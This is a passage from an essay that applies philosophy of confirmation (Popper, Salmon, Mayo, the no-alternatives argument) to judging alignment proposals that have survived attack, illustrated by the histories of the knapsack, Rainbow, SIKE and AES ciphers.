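However, Popper's own formula doesn't reward bold claims. With P(e|h) and P(e) fixed, the corroboration score C is higher for hypotheses that were more probable beforehand (Sprenger 2015, *Two Impossibility Results for Measures of Corroboration*). Sprenger also proves that any measure that depends on how much a hypothesis raises the probability of the evidence will fail either to reward both testability and successful prediction or to meet some other reasonable condition.

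One of Sprenger's conditions is that adding an untested claim to a theory must not make it better corroborated. The interference pattern in the double-slit experiment supports the wave theory of light, but it gives no extra support to that theory combined with the claim that the chicken came before the egg. The same mistake is easier to miss in alignment. If researchers try and fail to break a training method on current models, and its author claims that it also works on far more capable ones, the claim about the more capable models hasn't passed a test.

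Popper also argued against using base rates, such as calling a hypothesis probable because it belongs to a series in which three quarters of the hypotheses are true. He objected that we never know which hypotheses are true, and that if we counted the unrefuted ones instead, we would have to give even the refuted ones a probability of three quarters. Bayes' rule answers the second objection, because an accepted break lowers the probability of soundness to about zero whatever the base rate was. The first objection is a real difficulty, because counting broken ciphers gives only the minimum share that was flawed, and some of the unbroken ones are presumably flawed too.

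### Salmon's objection

A bank choosing a cipher wants to know whether it will hold next year. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, in *Rational Prediction* (1981), pressed a question he had raised against Popper for years: why should corroboration matter to anyone who needs a prediction, if it only reports past performance? For example, the claims "nobody will find a practical attack on AES" and "somebody will find one in 2030" both fit everything that has happened so far, but they would lead someone encrypting records that must stay secret until 2040 to opposite decisions. On Popper's account, the record of failed attacks makes neither claim more probable. Salmon complained that Popper had given no reason at all, let alone a conclusive one, for preferring one prediction to the other.

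John Watkins, a follower of Popper, replied that someone who has to act should choose the better corroborated hypothesis "since he has nothing else to go on". Salmon answered that there are plenty of other things to go on, such as tossing a coin or picking whichever hypothesis has fewer letters. These methods are silly, but Watkins had to show that corroboration was better.

Popper replied that we should not *rely* on any theory, because nobody can show that it is reliable, but that we should *prefer* the best-tested one. He said he knew of nothing more rational than a well-conducted critical discussion. Salmon objected that the best-tested theory might be the best explanation so far, but Popper had repeatedly said that success in tests implies nothing about future performance. Salmon added that if no method of prediction has any justification, one could equally say that nothing is more rational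 than believing fortune cookies.

Maxwell (1972) had already complained that Popper gave no reason to think his rules would serve the aims of science better than any others. *Criticism of Salmon on Popper* (2010), a blog post by a defender of Popper, argues that Salmon left the criticism of induction itself untouched. According to the post, the belief that the world has regularities is one more conjecture, which we may keep as long as it withstands criticism.

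That defence may be enough for the bank, because it has to encrypt its records somehow and can follow the advice to use the best-tested cipher even if nobody can justify that advice from first principles. It's much less help to a company deciding whether to deploy a powerful AI system or wait, because the best-tested alignment proposal might have only a 5% chance of being sound while each of its rivals has 1%. A Popperian could criticise deployment as too dangerous, but it's hard to see how without estimating the probability that the proposal will fail.

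In *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, John Norton agrees with Salmon and argues that Popper's tests also rely on induction. Popper wanted theories to make risky predictions, which we would expect to fail if we didn't have the theory, but we can form that expectation only by reasoning from past experience. Similarly, we can call an attack severe only if we have some estimate of how often similar attackers find similar flaws, and we base that estimate mostly on what they found before. So someone who refuses to draw conclusions about the future from the past also can't say which records of surviving attacks are impressive.

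Deciding whether a theory has been refuted also takes judgement. In 1925 the physicist Dayton Miller reported measurements that contradicted special relativity. Norton recounts that Einstein conceded the theory would fail if Miller was right, but thought there was practically no chance of that and invited readers to bet on a fault in the experiments. A reported break of a safety proposal may also be mistaken, so colleagues have to judge whether to accept it.

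### Mayo's severity requirement

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, kept Popper's idea of severe tests and tried to justify trusting them. In her view, the school that grew out of Popper's work made little progress because it never justified its central principle. Mayo (2006) states that principle in *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny* as the requirement that data count as evidence for a hypothesis only if they severely test it. Her own account of severity requires that the result fit the claim and that the test had a high probability of producing a worse fit if the claim were false.

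Suppose two people attack a new cipher and neither breaks it. One is a specialist who spends three months using techniques that would expose nine in ten flawed ciphers of this type. The other spends an afternoon checking whether the output looks random, which would expose about one in ten. Both results fit the claim that the cipher is sound. Only the specialist's attack is severe, because a flawed cipher would probably have failed it. On Mayo's account, the randomness check provides no evidence of soundness, because most flawed ciphers would pass it.

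A Bayesian would give the specialist's failure a Bayes factor of 10 and the other failure a factor of 1.1. For a single attack, the difference between 1.1 and "no evidence" hardly matters. It needn't matter for fifty attacks either, because fifty independent attempts of the weaker kind have a 99.5% chance of exposing a flaw if there is one, so together they can make up a severe test even though none of them does alone.

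A blind spot shared by all the attackers also limits severity. If the whole pool of attackers would miss 30% of flawed ciphers, no number of their attacks can severely test the claim that the cipher is sound. The attacks may still severely test the narrower claim that the cipher has no flaw of the kinds these attackers can see. Even someone who prefers Bayesian methods can benefit from Mayo's habit of saying which errors a test could have caught and claiming only that those are absent.

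Mayo and the Bayesians disagree most seriously about base rates. Suppose the specialist examines a thousand amateur ciphers, only one of which is sound. The sound one survives, and so do about 100 of the flawed ones. Each survivor has passed a test that a flawed cipher had a 90% chance of failing, but has only about a 1% chance of being sound. Mayo objects to giving a particular hypothesis a probability based on the population it came from, because the flaws in the other ciphers are not something the test revealed about this one.

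That is true, but a bank that ignored them would trust about a hundred bad ciphers for each good one. When there is a decent count of comparable cases, the Bayesian verdict is the one to act on. For alignment proposals, the starting figure is closer to a guess, which gives Mayo's approach a practical advantage. A critic can report how likely the attack was to expose a flaw without estimating what share of proposals are sound, and readers can apply their own estimates. The two schools agree on which of the two attacks deserves attention but differ on whether passing the better one is enough.

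Who attacked a safety proposal, and how, is part of the evidence about it, so the objection Norton would raise to making so much of how a test came about doesn't work here. He thinks the support for a theory depends on the evidence we now have, whether scientists got it through daring predictions or by accident. That seems right for one of his examples, charred bones at an archaeological site.

### When absence of evidence counts

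The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford (2007), in *The Rationality of Informal Argumentation*, argued that some arguments from ignorance are good and others bad, and that Bayes' rule explains the difference. Logic textbooks list this form of argument as a fallacy, and "nobody has found a flaw, so there isn't one" sounds like an example of it. It is a bad argument to say that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't, since people would have failed to prove that whether or not there were ghosts. It's a much better argument to say that a drug is safe because a series of careful trials found no harmful effects, since the trials would probably have found any that existed.

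The philosopher Elliott Sober (2009) argues in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* that when we are more likely to find something if it exists than if it doesn't, failing to find it is some evidence that it doesn't exist, though perhaps a negligible amount. He discusses an old example in which someone pulls in a net and finds that every fish in it is more than ten inches long. If the holes in the net are ten inches wide, the catch is not evidence that the lake has no smaller fish, because they would have slipped through. Casting the same net again would not provide that evidence either.

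Both analyses depend mainly on detection probability. They also show why "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is poor advice as a general rule, since it holds for the net but not for the drug trials.

### The no-alternatives argument

Physicists can't test string theory directly, because its characteristic effects are probably many orders of magnitude beyond the reach of present experiments. Some trust it anyway, partly because they have searched for alternative theories and found none. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) asked whether failing to find alternatives can be evidence for a theory. It would be an unusual kind of evidence, because string theory doesn't predict whether physicists will find any.

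Their model has four variables:

- T is whether the theory is empirically adequate, which means that it agrees with all past and future observations.
- F is whether scientists have failed to find an alternative.
- Y is the number of alternatives that exist, including those nobody has thought of. An alternative must satisfy the same theoretical constraints and fit the existing data, but predict something different for future experiments.
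- D is the difficulty of the search, which covers how hard the problem is and how clever and well equipped the scientists are.

The number of alternatives, Y, provides the missing connection. If few alternatives exist, scientists are more likely to find none, and the theory they do have is more likely to be right. Dawid and colleagues turn this into five assumptions:

1. If we already knew how many alternatives exist, learning that scientists had found none would tell us nothing more about whether the theory is adequate.
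2. The difficulty of the search is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. More alternatives never make it more likely that scientists find none, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. More alternatives never make it more likely that the theory is adequate.
5. For at least two possible numbers of alternatives, the larger number makes the theory less likely to be adequate and, at some level of difficulty, makes it less likely that scientists find none.

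They prove from these assumptions that failing to find an alternative raises the probability that the theory is adequate. The proof compares the possible numbers of alternatives two at a time. For each pair, it multiplies the difference in the probability that the theory is adequate by the difference in the probability that scientists find nothing. Assumptions 3 and 4 ensure that no product is negative, and assumption 5 ensures that at least one is positive. The total confirmation is a weighted sum of these products, so it is positive too.

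Here is an example with invented numbers. There is a 50% chance that a theory has no alternatives. If it has none, it is 90% likely to be adequate. Otherwise it has four alternatives and is 30% likely to be adequate, and scientists who search for alternatives have a 40% chance of missing all four. Before the search, the theory has a 60% chance of being adequate. If the search finds nothing, the chance rises to 73%.

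The result still holds if there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as we aren't certain that there are. Dawid and colleagues call a sceptic who is certain of this "dogmatic". Popper was such a sceptic. He thought that the number of competing theories always remains infinite, however many we refute, so he would have rejected the argument at this point.

Dawid and colleagues' best example is the Higgs mechanism, which explains why certain particles have mass. Physicists had strongly believed in it since the 1980s, long before they had direct evidence, because nobody could find another account that fitted the data. They were confident only in the general mechanism and did not put much trust in any one of its several detailed versions.

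### The search may simply be too hard

Scientists may also have found no alternative because the problem is too hard for them, a difficulty that Dawid and colleagues raise. The failure to find one confirms both the theory and the claim that the search is hard, and it may confirm the second more strongly.

This happens in the invented example if we fill in where the 40% came from. Suppose the search is equally likely to be easy or hard. In an easy search, scientists would certainly find one of the four alternatives, and in a hard one they would miss them all 80% of the time. When they find nothing, the probability that the search is hard rises from 50% to 64%, a factor of 1.29, while the probability that the theory is adequate rises from 60% to 73%, a factor of only 1.21. Dawid and colleagues conclude that their theorem isn't enough by itself, because anyone using the argument also has to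 show that failing to find alternatives supports the theory more than it supports the idea that the search is hard. They think this is difficult to prove in general.

How much support the theory gets depends on someone's initial beliefs (priors) about the number of alternatives. The philosopher Tushar Menon has objected that the argument becomes significant only with suitably tuned priors. If we start the example with a 5% chance that there are no alternatives instead of 50%, a failed search raises the theory's probability only from 33% to 37%.

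Dawid and colleagues respond to this dependence on personal belief with a second argument, which they call meta-inductive. Suppose earlier theories in the same research programme often made predictions that later came true. If each theory had had many alternatives, it would be surprising that scientists so often chose the right one. So each probably had few alternatives, and we can take that as a starting estimate for the next theory. They admit that this is only a sketch and that it doesn't work for philosophical theories, which have no record of success and failure in experiments. An alignment proposal that consists mainly of an argument about future systems has the same problem.

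### Objections to the assumptions

Philippe van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, thinks the proof assumes what it sets out to show. He objects to the step from the number of alternatives to the probability of the theory, and asks why a theory should be less likely to be right because a hundred others exist that nobody has thought of. Dawid and colleagues say that scientists have no perfectly reliable way of picking the right theory when wrong ones also fit the data. Van Basshuysen replies that scientists don't pick theories at random, and that the number of alternatives isn't an observation about particles or anything else the theory describes. An empiricist who rejects that kind of evidence will also reject assumption 4.

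He also offers a counterexample. Ten rival hypotheses each have a probability of 10%, and the first five all imply some background hypothesis, which therefore starts at 50%. When the first rival is eliminated, the background hypothesis falls to 44%. Van Basshuysen then lowers the four remaining rivals that depend on it to about 9.9% each, so eliminating an alternative has made them less probable. This seems to count the elimination twice. Ordinary updating already lowers the background hypothesis to 44%, and it leaves all nine survivors at 11.1%. His revised probabilities add up to about 101%. The complaint about circularity doesn't depend on this example, though, and it is harder to answer.

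Frederik Herzberg (2014), in *A Note on “The No Alternatives Argument”*, examined assumption 2. Hard problems may well have few solutions, in which case difficulty and the number of alternatives are not independent. He proved a more general version of the theorem that doesn't need independence, so the basic result doesn't require this assumption.

### From alternatives to flaws

The argument changes considerably if we replace "alternative" with "flaw". Let T mean that a proposal's claim is true, and F that attackers have found no flaws in the proposal. Let Y be the number of flaws it has, and D how hard they are to find. By definition, a proposal is sound if and only if it has no flaws.

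Assumptions 1 and 4 now hold automatically, because if we know the number of flaws, we know whether the proposal is sound, and adding flaws can't make it sounder. Van Basshuysen doubted that unknown rivals have any bearing on whether a theory is right, but his objection doesn't apply here, since an unknown flaw clearly affects whether a proposal is sound. Assumption 3 is plausible, with small exceptions, such as one bug in a program hiding another. Assumption 5 requires only that the proposal might be sound, that it might be flawed, and that the attackers had some chance of finding a flaw.

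Assumption 2 is the doubtful one. A complicated proposal gives its author more chances to make mistakes and gives critics more to search, so the proposals with the most flaws may also be the hardest to check. Surviving attacks still can't lower confidence in a proposal, because sound proposals always survive, but it can raise confidence by less. Suppose 20 of 100 proposals are sound, and attackers find 80% of flawed simple proposals but only 10% of flawed complicated ones. If half of the flawed proposals are complicated, 44 flawed proposals survive and a survivor has a 31% chance of being sound. If all of them are complicated, 72 survive and the chance is 22%, barely above the 20% chance before any attacks.

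All this assumes the claim stays the same. If the author rewrites it after each objection, as Imre Lakatos described mathematicians doing, the earlier attacks tested a different proposal.

The worry about difficulty applies here too, and it may be the most important result in this literature for alignment. Suppose a proposal has a 5% chance of being sound, and there is a 50% chance that its critics would find 90% of flaws of this kind and a 50% chance that they would find none. If they search and find nothing, the chance that the proposal is sound rises from 5% to about 9%, and the chance that the critics can't find such flaws rises from 50% to 87%.

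On the ratio measure that Dawid and colleagues use, both probabilities have risen by the same factor, about 1.75. In this version of the argument, the probability of soundness always rises by at least as large a factor as the probability of difficulty, because a sound proposal is certain to survive. This is of little help to someone deciding whether to rely on the proposal, because they have mainly learned that the critics probably couldn't have found a flaw even if there was one.

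The same failure would be stronger evidence of soundness for a new cipher from an experienced team. Cryptographers have broken many ciphers, so we know they can find many kinds of flaws, and the "too hard" explanation is much less likely from the start. If its initial probability is 5% instead of 50%, and the cipher has an even chance of being sound, a failed search raises the chance of soundness from 50% to 87%.

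### Unconceived alternatives

Kyle Stanford (2006), in *Exceeding Our Grasp*, used the history of science to argue that scientists are bad at the search for alternatives that the no-alternatives argument depends on. He claimed that scientists repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of when the evidence supported another theory just as well, one that nobody had yet imagined and that later scientists came to accept. For example, eighteenth-century physicists accepted Newton's theory of gravity without comparing it with general relativity, which nobody had conceived of yet.

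One of Stanford's main cases is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin proposed that the parts of the body give off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. On this theory, a child resembles a parent because the parent's body helped produce the material the child grows from. But they could also resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material. According to Stanford, Darwin seems never to have thought of this explanation, although it fitted the facts he was trying to explain.

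Stanford's argument reverses the meta-inductive argument of Dawid and colleagues, who take a run of successful predictions as a sign that few alternatives existed. Stanford argues that because scientists have repeatedly missed alternatives, their failure to think of one is weak evidence that none exists. Both arguments can be right about different fields. Particle physicists correctly expected a Higgs particle, while nineteenth-century biologists missed important possibilities about heredity. So a failure to find alternatives should be judged by the track record of that particular kind of search.

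Finding a flaw is easier than finding a rival theory in one respect, because a critic needs only one case in which the claim fails and doesn't have to replace the claim. A cryptographer can break a cipher without designing a better one. But Stanford's examples are also a reason to worry about attacks that nobody has imagined yet. The biclique attack on AES was once one of these.

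## What happened to ciphers that had survived public attack

Cryptographers have longer and more precisely dated records of failed attacks than any other group of attackers. They publish designs in full and can usually agree quickly on whether an attack works, so it is possible to count how many schemes were broken after earlier expert attacks had failed.

### How often survivors failed later

A large quantum computer could break most public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on a secret key or check a signature over an open network. In 2017 NIST collected 69 candidate replacements and invited everyone to attack them. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, who worked on some of the candidates, counted the failures in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023). He counted a submission as failed if public attacks can now break its smallest proposed version with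 less computation than it takes to break AES with a 128-bit key.

| Group of submissions | Known failures by 2023 |
|---|---|
| All 69 | 48% |
| Those still unbroken at the end of the first round, in early 2019 | 25% |
| Those NIST chose for the second round | 36% |

These were serious entries, many of them from experienced teams, and nearly half failed within six years.

The first two rows imply that attackers broke about 21 submissions in the first round, which lasted a little over a year, and about 12 more in the next four years. So attackers found at most 64% of the flawed submissions in the first round. Surviving that round raised the odds that a submission was sound by a Bayes factor of about 2.75, from roughly even to 3 to 1. These odds are optimistic, because Bernstein could count only the flaws that somebody had found. If six of the 36 unbroken submissions are also flawed, then more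 than a third of the first-round survivors were flawed.

Surprisingly, the third row shows that the submissions NIST's experts picked did worse than those that had merely survived. Perhaps NIST favoured fast schemes with small keys, which teams can achieve by leaving a smaller safety margin against better attacks. Or attackers may have found more flaws in the schemes NIST had picked because they concentrated on them, since breaking a likely future standard makes a better paper. In that case the 25% is too low, because some of the neglected schemes are flawed too. We can't tell from the percentages alone which explanation is right, but they don't support the idea that expert selection makes a scheme safer than a year of survival does.

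### Merkle and Hellman's knapsacks

Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published one of the first public-key ciphers in 1978. The sender encodes a message as a choice of numbers from a public list and sends their total. Working out which numbers were chosen is called the knapsack problem, and nobody knows a fast method that works for every list.

The recipient needs a shortcut, so she starts from an easy list in which each number is larger than all the earlier ones together, such as 2, 3, 7, 15. A total of 18 must include 15, which leaves 3. She then disguises the list by multiplying each number by 10 and taking the remainder after division by 31, and publishes the result: 20, 30, 8, 26. Someone who sends her 30 + 26 = 56 has picked the second and fourth numbers. She multiplies 56 by 28, which undoes the multiplication by 10, takes the remainder again and gets 18.

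Merkle offered $100 to anyone who could break the basic version of the Merkle-Hellman knapsack cipher, and Adi Shamir did it in 1982. Shamir realised that many multipliers besides the recipient's own turn the public list into an easy one, and he found one using Hendrik Lenstra's recent method for integer problems. Merkle then offered $1,000 for breaking a version in which the list is disguised several times. Ernest Brickell won that prize in 1984 by breaking a list disguised forty times, which took about an hour on a Cray-1 supercomputer.

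The general knapsack problem is still hard. Merkle and Hellman's lists were a special kind, and that was enough for Shamir.

### Rainbow

Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt proposed the signature scheme Rainbow in 2005. Its public key is a set of quadratic equations in many unknowns, and a signature is a solution to them. Solving such equations is hard in general, but the signer knows a secret structure that lets her solve them in layers. Rainbow became one of NIST's three finalists for signatures.

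Ward Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM, published an attack that weakened Rainbow in 2020 and a much better one in 2022. In *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, the 2022 paper, he recovered secret keys at the lowest of the three security levels in an average of 53 hours. The attacker picks a direction at random and uses it to derive linear equations from the public quadratic ones. For roughly one direction in sixteen, part of the secret structure also satisfies these linear equations, which leave far fewer unknowns to solve for. Otherwise, the attacker tries another direction.

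Rainbow was seventeen years old by then. Beullens needed no new hardware and little computing, and the mathematics could have been worked out in 2005.

### SIKE

SIKE, a method for agreeing on a key, grew out of SIDH, a scheme that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. Two people each take a secret walk through an enormous graph whose nodes are elliptic curves, and publish the curve where it ends. Each then repeats their own walk from the other's published curve, and they arrive at the same curve, which gives them their key. For this to work, they must also publish what their walks did to some fixed points on the starting curve. Nobody knew how to use that extra information against the real scheme.

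Costello, a member of the SIKE team, argued for trusting the scheme after its first ten years. *The Case for SIKE* compared its record with the first decades of other well-known schemes. A method that Leonard Adleman published in 1979 would have broken the parameters Diffie and Hellman proposed in 1976. By 1988 attackers had reduced the computation needed to break Robert McEliece's 1978 scheme by a factor of about two thousand. SIKE's estimated security had instead risen, because researchers had shown that the best attack needed more memory than exists on Earth, so the team had shortened SIKE's keys.

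Costello also counted failed attacks in SIKE's favour. Chloe Martindale and Lorenz Panny had published a list of approaches they had tried without success, which he called evidence that "smart people have been working to try and break" the problem. In June 2021 the team also offered prizes of $5,000 and $50,000 for breaking two deliberately small versions. Two researchers soon won the smaller prize using the known method and a lot of computing, about as the security analysis had predicted.

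NIST advanced SIKE to its fourth round on 5 July 2022. On 30 July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven posted a program that broke it. Sutherland (2022) reported in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* that the program solved the $50,000 challenge in less than five minutes on one processor core. The program broke the smallest full version of SIKE in under an hour and the largest in about twenty hours. Nine days after Castryck and Decru's paper appeared, Pope (2022) described a version for free software in *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath*, so anyone could check the attack by running it.

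The attack depends on a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997, fourteen years before SIDH. Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* recounts that Decru was trying to build on SIDH when he noticed that his approach might break it. He and Castryck came across Kani's paper while reading around the subject, and then worked out the attack in "one or two days." The theorem relates pairs of elliptic curves to more complicated surfaces, and an attacker can use it with the extra points to find which way Alice went at each step. Kristin Lauter, who had helped develop this kind of cryptography and had also worked on those surfaces, was annoyed with herself for not thinking of it.

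Since 2017, Christophe Petit and others had used the extra points to attack lopsided variants of SIDH, in which one person's walk is much longer than the other's. Costello thought that if such attacks ever reached SIKE, users could protect it by hiding certain facts about the starting curve. Castryck and Decru's attack did need a special starting curve, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *SIKE Broken* (2022). But Feisty Duck's *The End of SIDH and SIKE* reports that Damien Robert soon improved the attack to break SIDH completely without one, so Costello's repair would have failed almost at once.

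### AES

In 1998, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen submitted the cipher that became AES, which they had built to resist the strongest methods of attack then known. One was differential cryptanalysis, in which the attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for differences in the output that appear more often than chance would produce. Lim, Ng and Ng explain in *SoK* that no chain of differences through four rounds of AES has a probability above 2^−150. Only about 2^127 pairs of messages have any given difference, so an attacker who encrypted all of them still wouldn't expect to see the chain once.

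When AES won NIST's competition in 2000, Bruce Schneier predicted that someone would find an academic attack within five years and that nobody would ever use one to read AES traffic. The academic attack took longer than he predicted. In 2009 cryptographers attacked the full version with a 256-bit key in 2^99.5 steps, but their attack works only if the victim encrypts messages under four keys related in a way the attacker chooses, which a sensible system never does. The biclique attack of 2011 doesn't need related keys, but Aumasson (2019) argues in *Too Much Crypto* that, once its need for data is included, it takes more resources in practice than trying every key.

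So after more than twenty years of work by a large research community, attacks on the full cipher have gained practically nothing.

### Which signs would have predicted this

| Scheme | Published | What happened | What the attacker could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsacks | 1978 | Basic version broken after 4 years | An easy list behind the public one |
| Rainbow | 2005 | Lowest security level broken after 17 years | Layers hidden in the equations |
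| SIKE | 2011 (as SIDH) | Broken after 11 years | Published images of fixed points |
| AES | 1998 | No practical attack | No comparable structure known |

A scheme's age would have been a poor guide to its security, since a bank that in 2021 trusted any scheme more than ten years old would have accepted both Rainbow and SIKE. Christopher Peikert, an expert on a rival family of schemes, pointed out in an article reposted by StatNano (2022) that a serious attack usually comes soon after a proposal gets attention, or follows a series of smaller advances. SIDH, by contrast, was completely broken after more than a decade in which attacks had made almost no progress.

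The number of analysts is a better guide, as far as anyone can estimate it. A whole field has studied AES, whereas the cryptographer Jonathan Katz guessed in the same article that fewer than fifty people in the world understood both the mathematics and the cryptography behind the SIKE attack. But counting analysts is not enough, because Lauter was presumably one of the fifty and did not find the attack. The chance of a break depended more on whether somebody connected SIDH with one particular theorem than on how many hours people spent.

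Mathematical structure separates the four cases perfectly. There is reason to expect it to matter, because a public-key scheme needs some regularity that its owner can exploit, and an attacker may find a way to exploit it too. Designers of ciphers like AES try to remove every regularity. Aumasson gives the example of the hash function BLAKE3, which is essentially a long sequence of additions, bit rotations and a bitwise operation called XOR. Addition and XOR each disrupt patterns that the other would preserve.

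But four cases is a small sample, and structure predicts failure less well outside them. Elliptic curves have a lot of structure, yet ordinary elliptic-curve cryptography has lasted since the mid-1980s. Victor Miller, one of its inventors, argued at the start that the best method against older schemes would probably not work on well-chosen curves. Bernstein (2025), in *Is elliptic-curve cryptography safe?*, notes that elliptic curves have kept their security level much better than the alternatives. A quantum computer would still break them, which is a separate issue.

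A more specific warning sign might be that a scheme gives attackers more to work with than the hard problem it is based on. Knapsack schemes, Rainbow and SIKE all did. In each case the general problem remained hard, and attackers broke the scheme through the additions that made it usable. This sign isn't reliable either, since McEliece's scheme also hides a special structure behind a general problem and is still considered secure after more than forty years.

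Costello had proposed another test: how long the best attack has gone without improving. By that standard, he wrote, SIKE was off to the best start of any public-key problem he could think of. His test ranked SIKE above McEliece's scheme, which attackers had repeatedly weakened a little, and that ranking was wrong. The best attack on SIKE was a general search for collisions that would work on almost any problem of the same form, and it made no use of SIKE's own mathematics. If such an attack goes a long time without improving, the scheme may have no weakness, or it may have one that nobody has found yet by studying its mathematics. Bernstein had said in 2020 that SIKE scared him "for being too new," even though it was one of only three submissions in the second round that he thought had suffered no losses.

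### What partial attacks add

A partial break shows how far attackers have got into a design. Aumasson describes attacks on shortened ciphers as negative results that cryptanalysts can publish as positive ones: they "still failed to attack the full version," but they got one round further than last time. This is mostly good news for the designer. Aumasson thinks the worst case is a cipher with no published attacks at all, and lack of analysis was one reason some candidates dropped out of NIST's hash function competition.

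The rounds that attackers cannot yet break are the cipher's security margin, and the published attacks show how it changes over time. Aumasson's talk version of *Too Much Crypto* lists the cost of the attacks on AES by year:

| Rounds attacked | Early cost | Later cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2^45 steps (1998) | about 2^16 steps (2019) |
| 6 | 2^72 steps (1998) | 2^44 steps (2000) |
| 7 | 2^155 steps (2000; useful only against longer keys) | 2^99 steps (2013) |

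Attackers reduced the work needed to break five rounds of AES by a factor of about half a billion, so they made a real effort and their methods improved. But the improvement didn't extend to eight rounds, and the AI-assisted attack of 2026 also reached only seven. Even the 2013 attack needs 2^100 bytes of storage, which is over 200 million times the capacity of all the hard drives shipped in 2016. If somebody published a practical attack on eight rounds tomorrow, AES users would have a smaller safety margin, but their data would still be secure and they'd have some time to react.

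Cryptanalysts also make the problem easier by changing a cipher's internal constants, assuming an attacker with unrealistic powers, or showing only that the output isn't perfectly random. These results are harder to compare than numbers of rounds. Hardly anyone has worried about a test that distinguishes twelve rounds of AES from random under strange conditions.

SIKE did have informative partial attacks, on lopsided variants of the scheme. These attacks used the same information that Castryck and Decru later used, and researchers kept improving them after Petit's first paper in 2017. In hindsight, that work was a better warning than the lack of progress on the collision search. It would still have been hard to act on at the time, because Martindale and Panny had considered whether Petit's method could reach SIKE's real parameters and thought it extremely unlikely.

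The prize challenges were also partial targets, but only as smaller copies of the whole scheme. If nobody solved them, that could confirm that the known attack was as slow as people thought. It gave little evidence about unknown attacks unless the money attracted someone who might find one, but Castryck and Decru started from a different problem.

### How much margin to keep

AES with a 128-bit key has three more rounds than known attacks can break. Schneier thought in 2009 that this margin was too small. His rule was that a cipher should have two or three times as many rounds as attackers can break, and he suggested raising the three versions of AES from 10, 12 and 14 rounds to 16, 20 and 28.

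In *Too Much Crypto*, Aumasson instead proposed fewer rounds: 9, 10 and 11 for AES, 8 rather than 20 for the cipher ChaCha, and 10 rather than 24 for the hash function SHA-3. He argues that designers choose high numbers at first because they fear an embarrassing break, and then nobody lowers them when the attacks fail to arrive. People who could argue for fewer rounds have little incentive to. Meanwhile, attacks on the major ciphers have shown diminishing returns. The best attack on seven rounds of ChaCha took about 2^248 steps in 2008 and about 2^235 a decade later, and both are far from practical. He also points out that real attackers nearly always get in through buggy software or stolen keys, so extra rounds may be protecting the strongest part of the system.

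*Too Much Crypto explained*, which Aumasson edited from a GPT 5.5 draft, gives BLAKE3 as an example of designers taking this advice. BLAKE3 uses fewer rounds than its predecessor and can spread its work across a modern processor, and many large software projects have adopted it. The text also acknowledges that margins are valuable and that predicting future attacks is "notoriously difficult."

That concession seems to me the strongest reason for keeping AES as it is.

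Dropping a round would make AES with a 128-bit key only about 1.1 times as fast, but someone who has recorded encrypted traffic can keep it until a better attack is found, and nobody can add rounds to it afterwards. Cutting rounds from ChaCha would make it 2.5 times as fast, which makes the choice harder. *Too Much Crypto* also describes a case where designers used too few rounds. The team behind SHA-3 built a faster scheme called Kravatte, with only four or six rounds in each part, and aimed for 128-bit security. Other cryptographers then found attacks that need between 2^28 and 2^51 steps, though they also need large amounts of data or memory.

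A wide margin helps only against attacks that get harder as the design gets bigger. Breaking SIKE's smallest version took one hour and breaking its largest took twenty, so longer keys would have delayed an attacker by less than a day. Aumasson makes a similar exception for ciphers with a flaw that doesn't depend on the number of rounds.

### Attacks that turned out to be wrong

Cryptographers can run an attack that takes an hour. If it would take 2^99 steps, they have to trust an analysis of it, and the analysis may contain mistakes. Bernstein and Chou (2024), in *CryptAttackTester*, collected examples:

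- In 1984 Claus Schnorr and Hendrik Lenstra announced a running time for a method of factoring large numbers. Lenstra and Carl Pomerance withdrew the claim in 1992.
- In 2010 Nick Howgrave-Graham and Antoine Joux published an algorithm for hard knapsack problems with n numbers, with a cost of about 2^(0.3113n). Alexander May and Alexander Meurer found a mistake, and the corrected exponent was 0.337n. At n = 256, that makes the attack nearly a hundred times slower.
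- In 2019 a paper claimed 0.255n for the same problem. Its authors withdrew it three months later.
- Also in 2019, a study of a quantum attack on certain lattice problems, which are related to several of NIST's candidates, concluded reassuringly that it would not beat an established method below a size of about 6,000. Other researchers found a sign error, and the figure fell to 2,000.

The knapsack mistakes made the problem look easier than it was, while the lattice mistake made it look harder. So a survival record can be wrong in either direction, even when everyone publishes honestly.

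Nobody knows how common such errors are. Bernstein and Chou object to the claim that they are rare, because people who make it don't give a rate. Checking proofs by computer wouldn't tell us the rate, since most of the best attacks rely partly on unproved assumptions about how an algorithm behaves. Nearly all the fast factoring methods rely on such assumptions, and ignoring those methods for lack of a proof would be dangerous.

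Their alternative is to make the analysis precise enough to test. The researcher writes out the attack in full for a simple model of a computer, and gives formulas for how much computation the attack needs and how likely it is to succeed. A program then simulates the attack and compares the results with the formulas. They did this for brute-force search of AES keys and for the leading family of attacks on McEliece's scheme. A simulation can only run small cases, so it may miss an error that matters at full size, but it would catch many ordinary errors.

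Small errors in estimating an attack's difficulty can matter even when the attack is far out of reach. According to Bernstein and Chou, NIST dropped NTRU-509 and kept Kyber-512, which uses more resources, apparently because it judged NTRU-509 slightly easier to break than AES and Kyber-512 slightly harder. People can also reasonably disagree about what to count. Aumasson argues that if an attack takes 2^100 steps but also needs 2^99 units of memory, the attacker would do better to spend the money on processors and try every key, even though that takes 2^128 steps.

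### Attacks that nobody published

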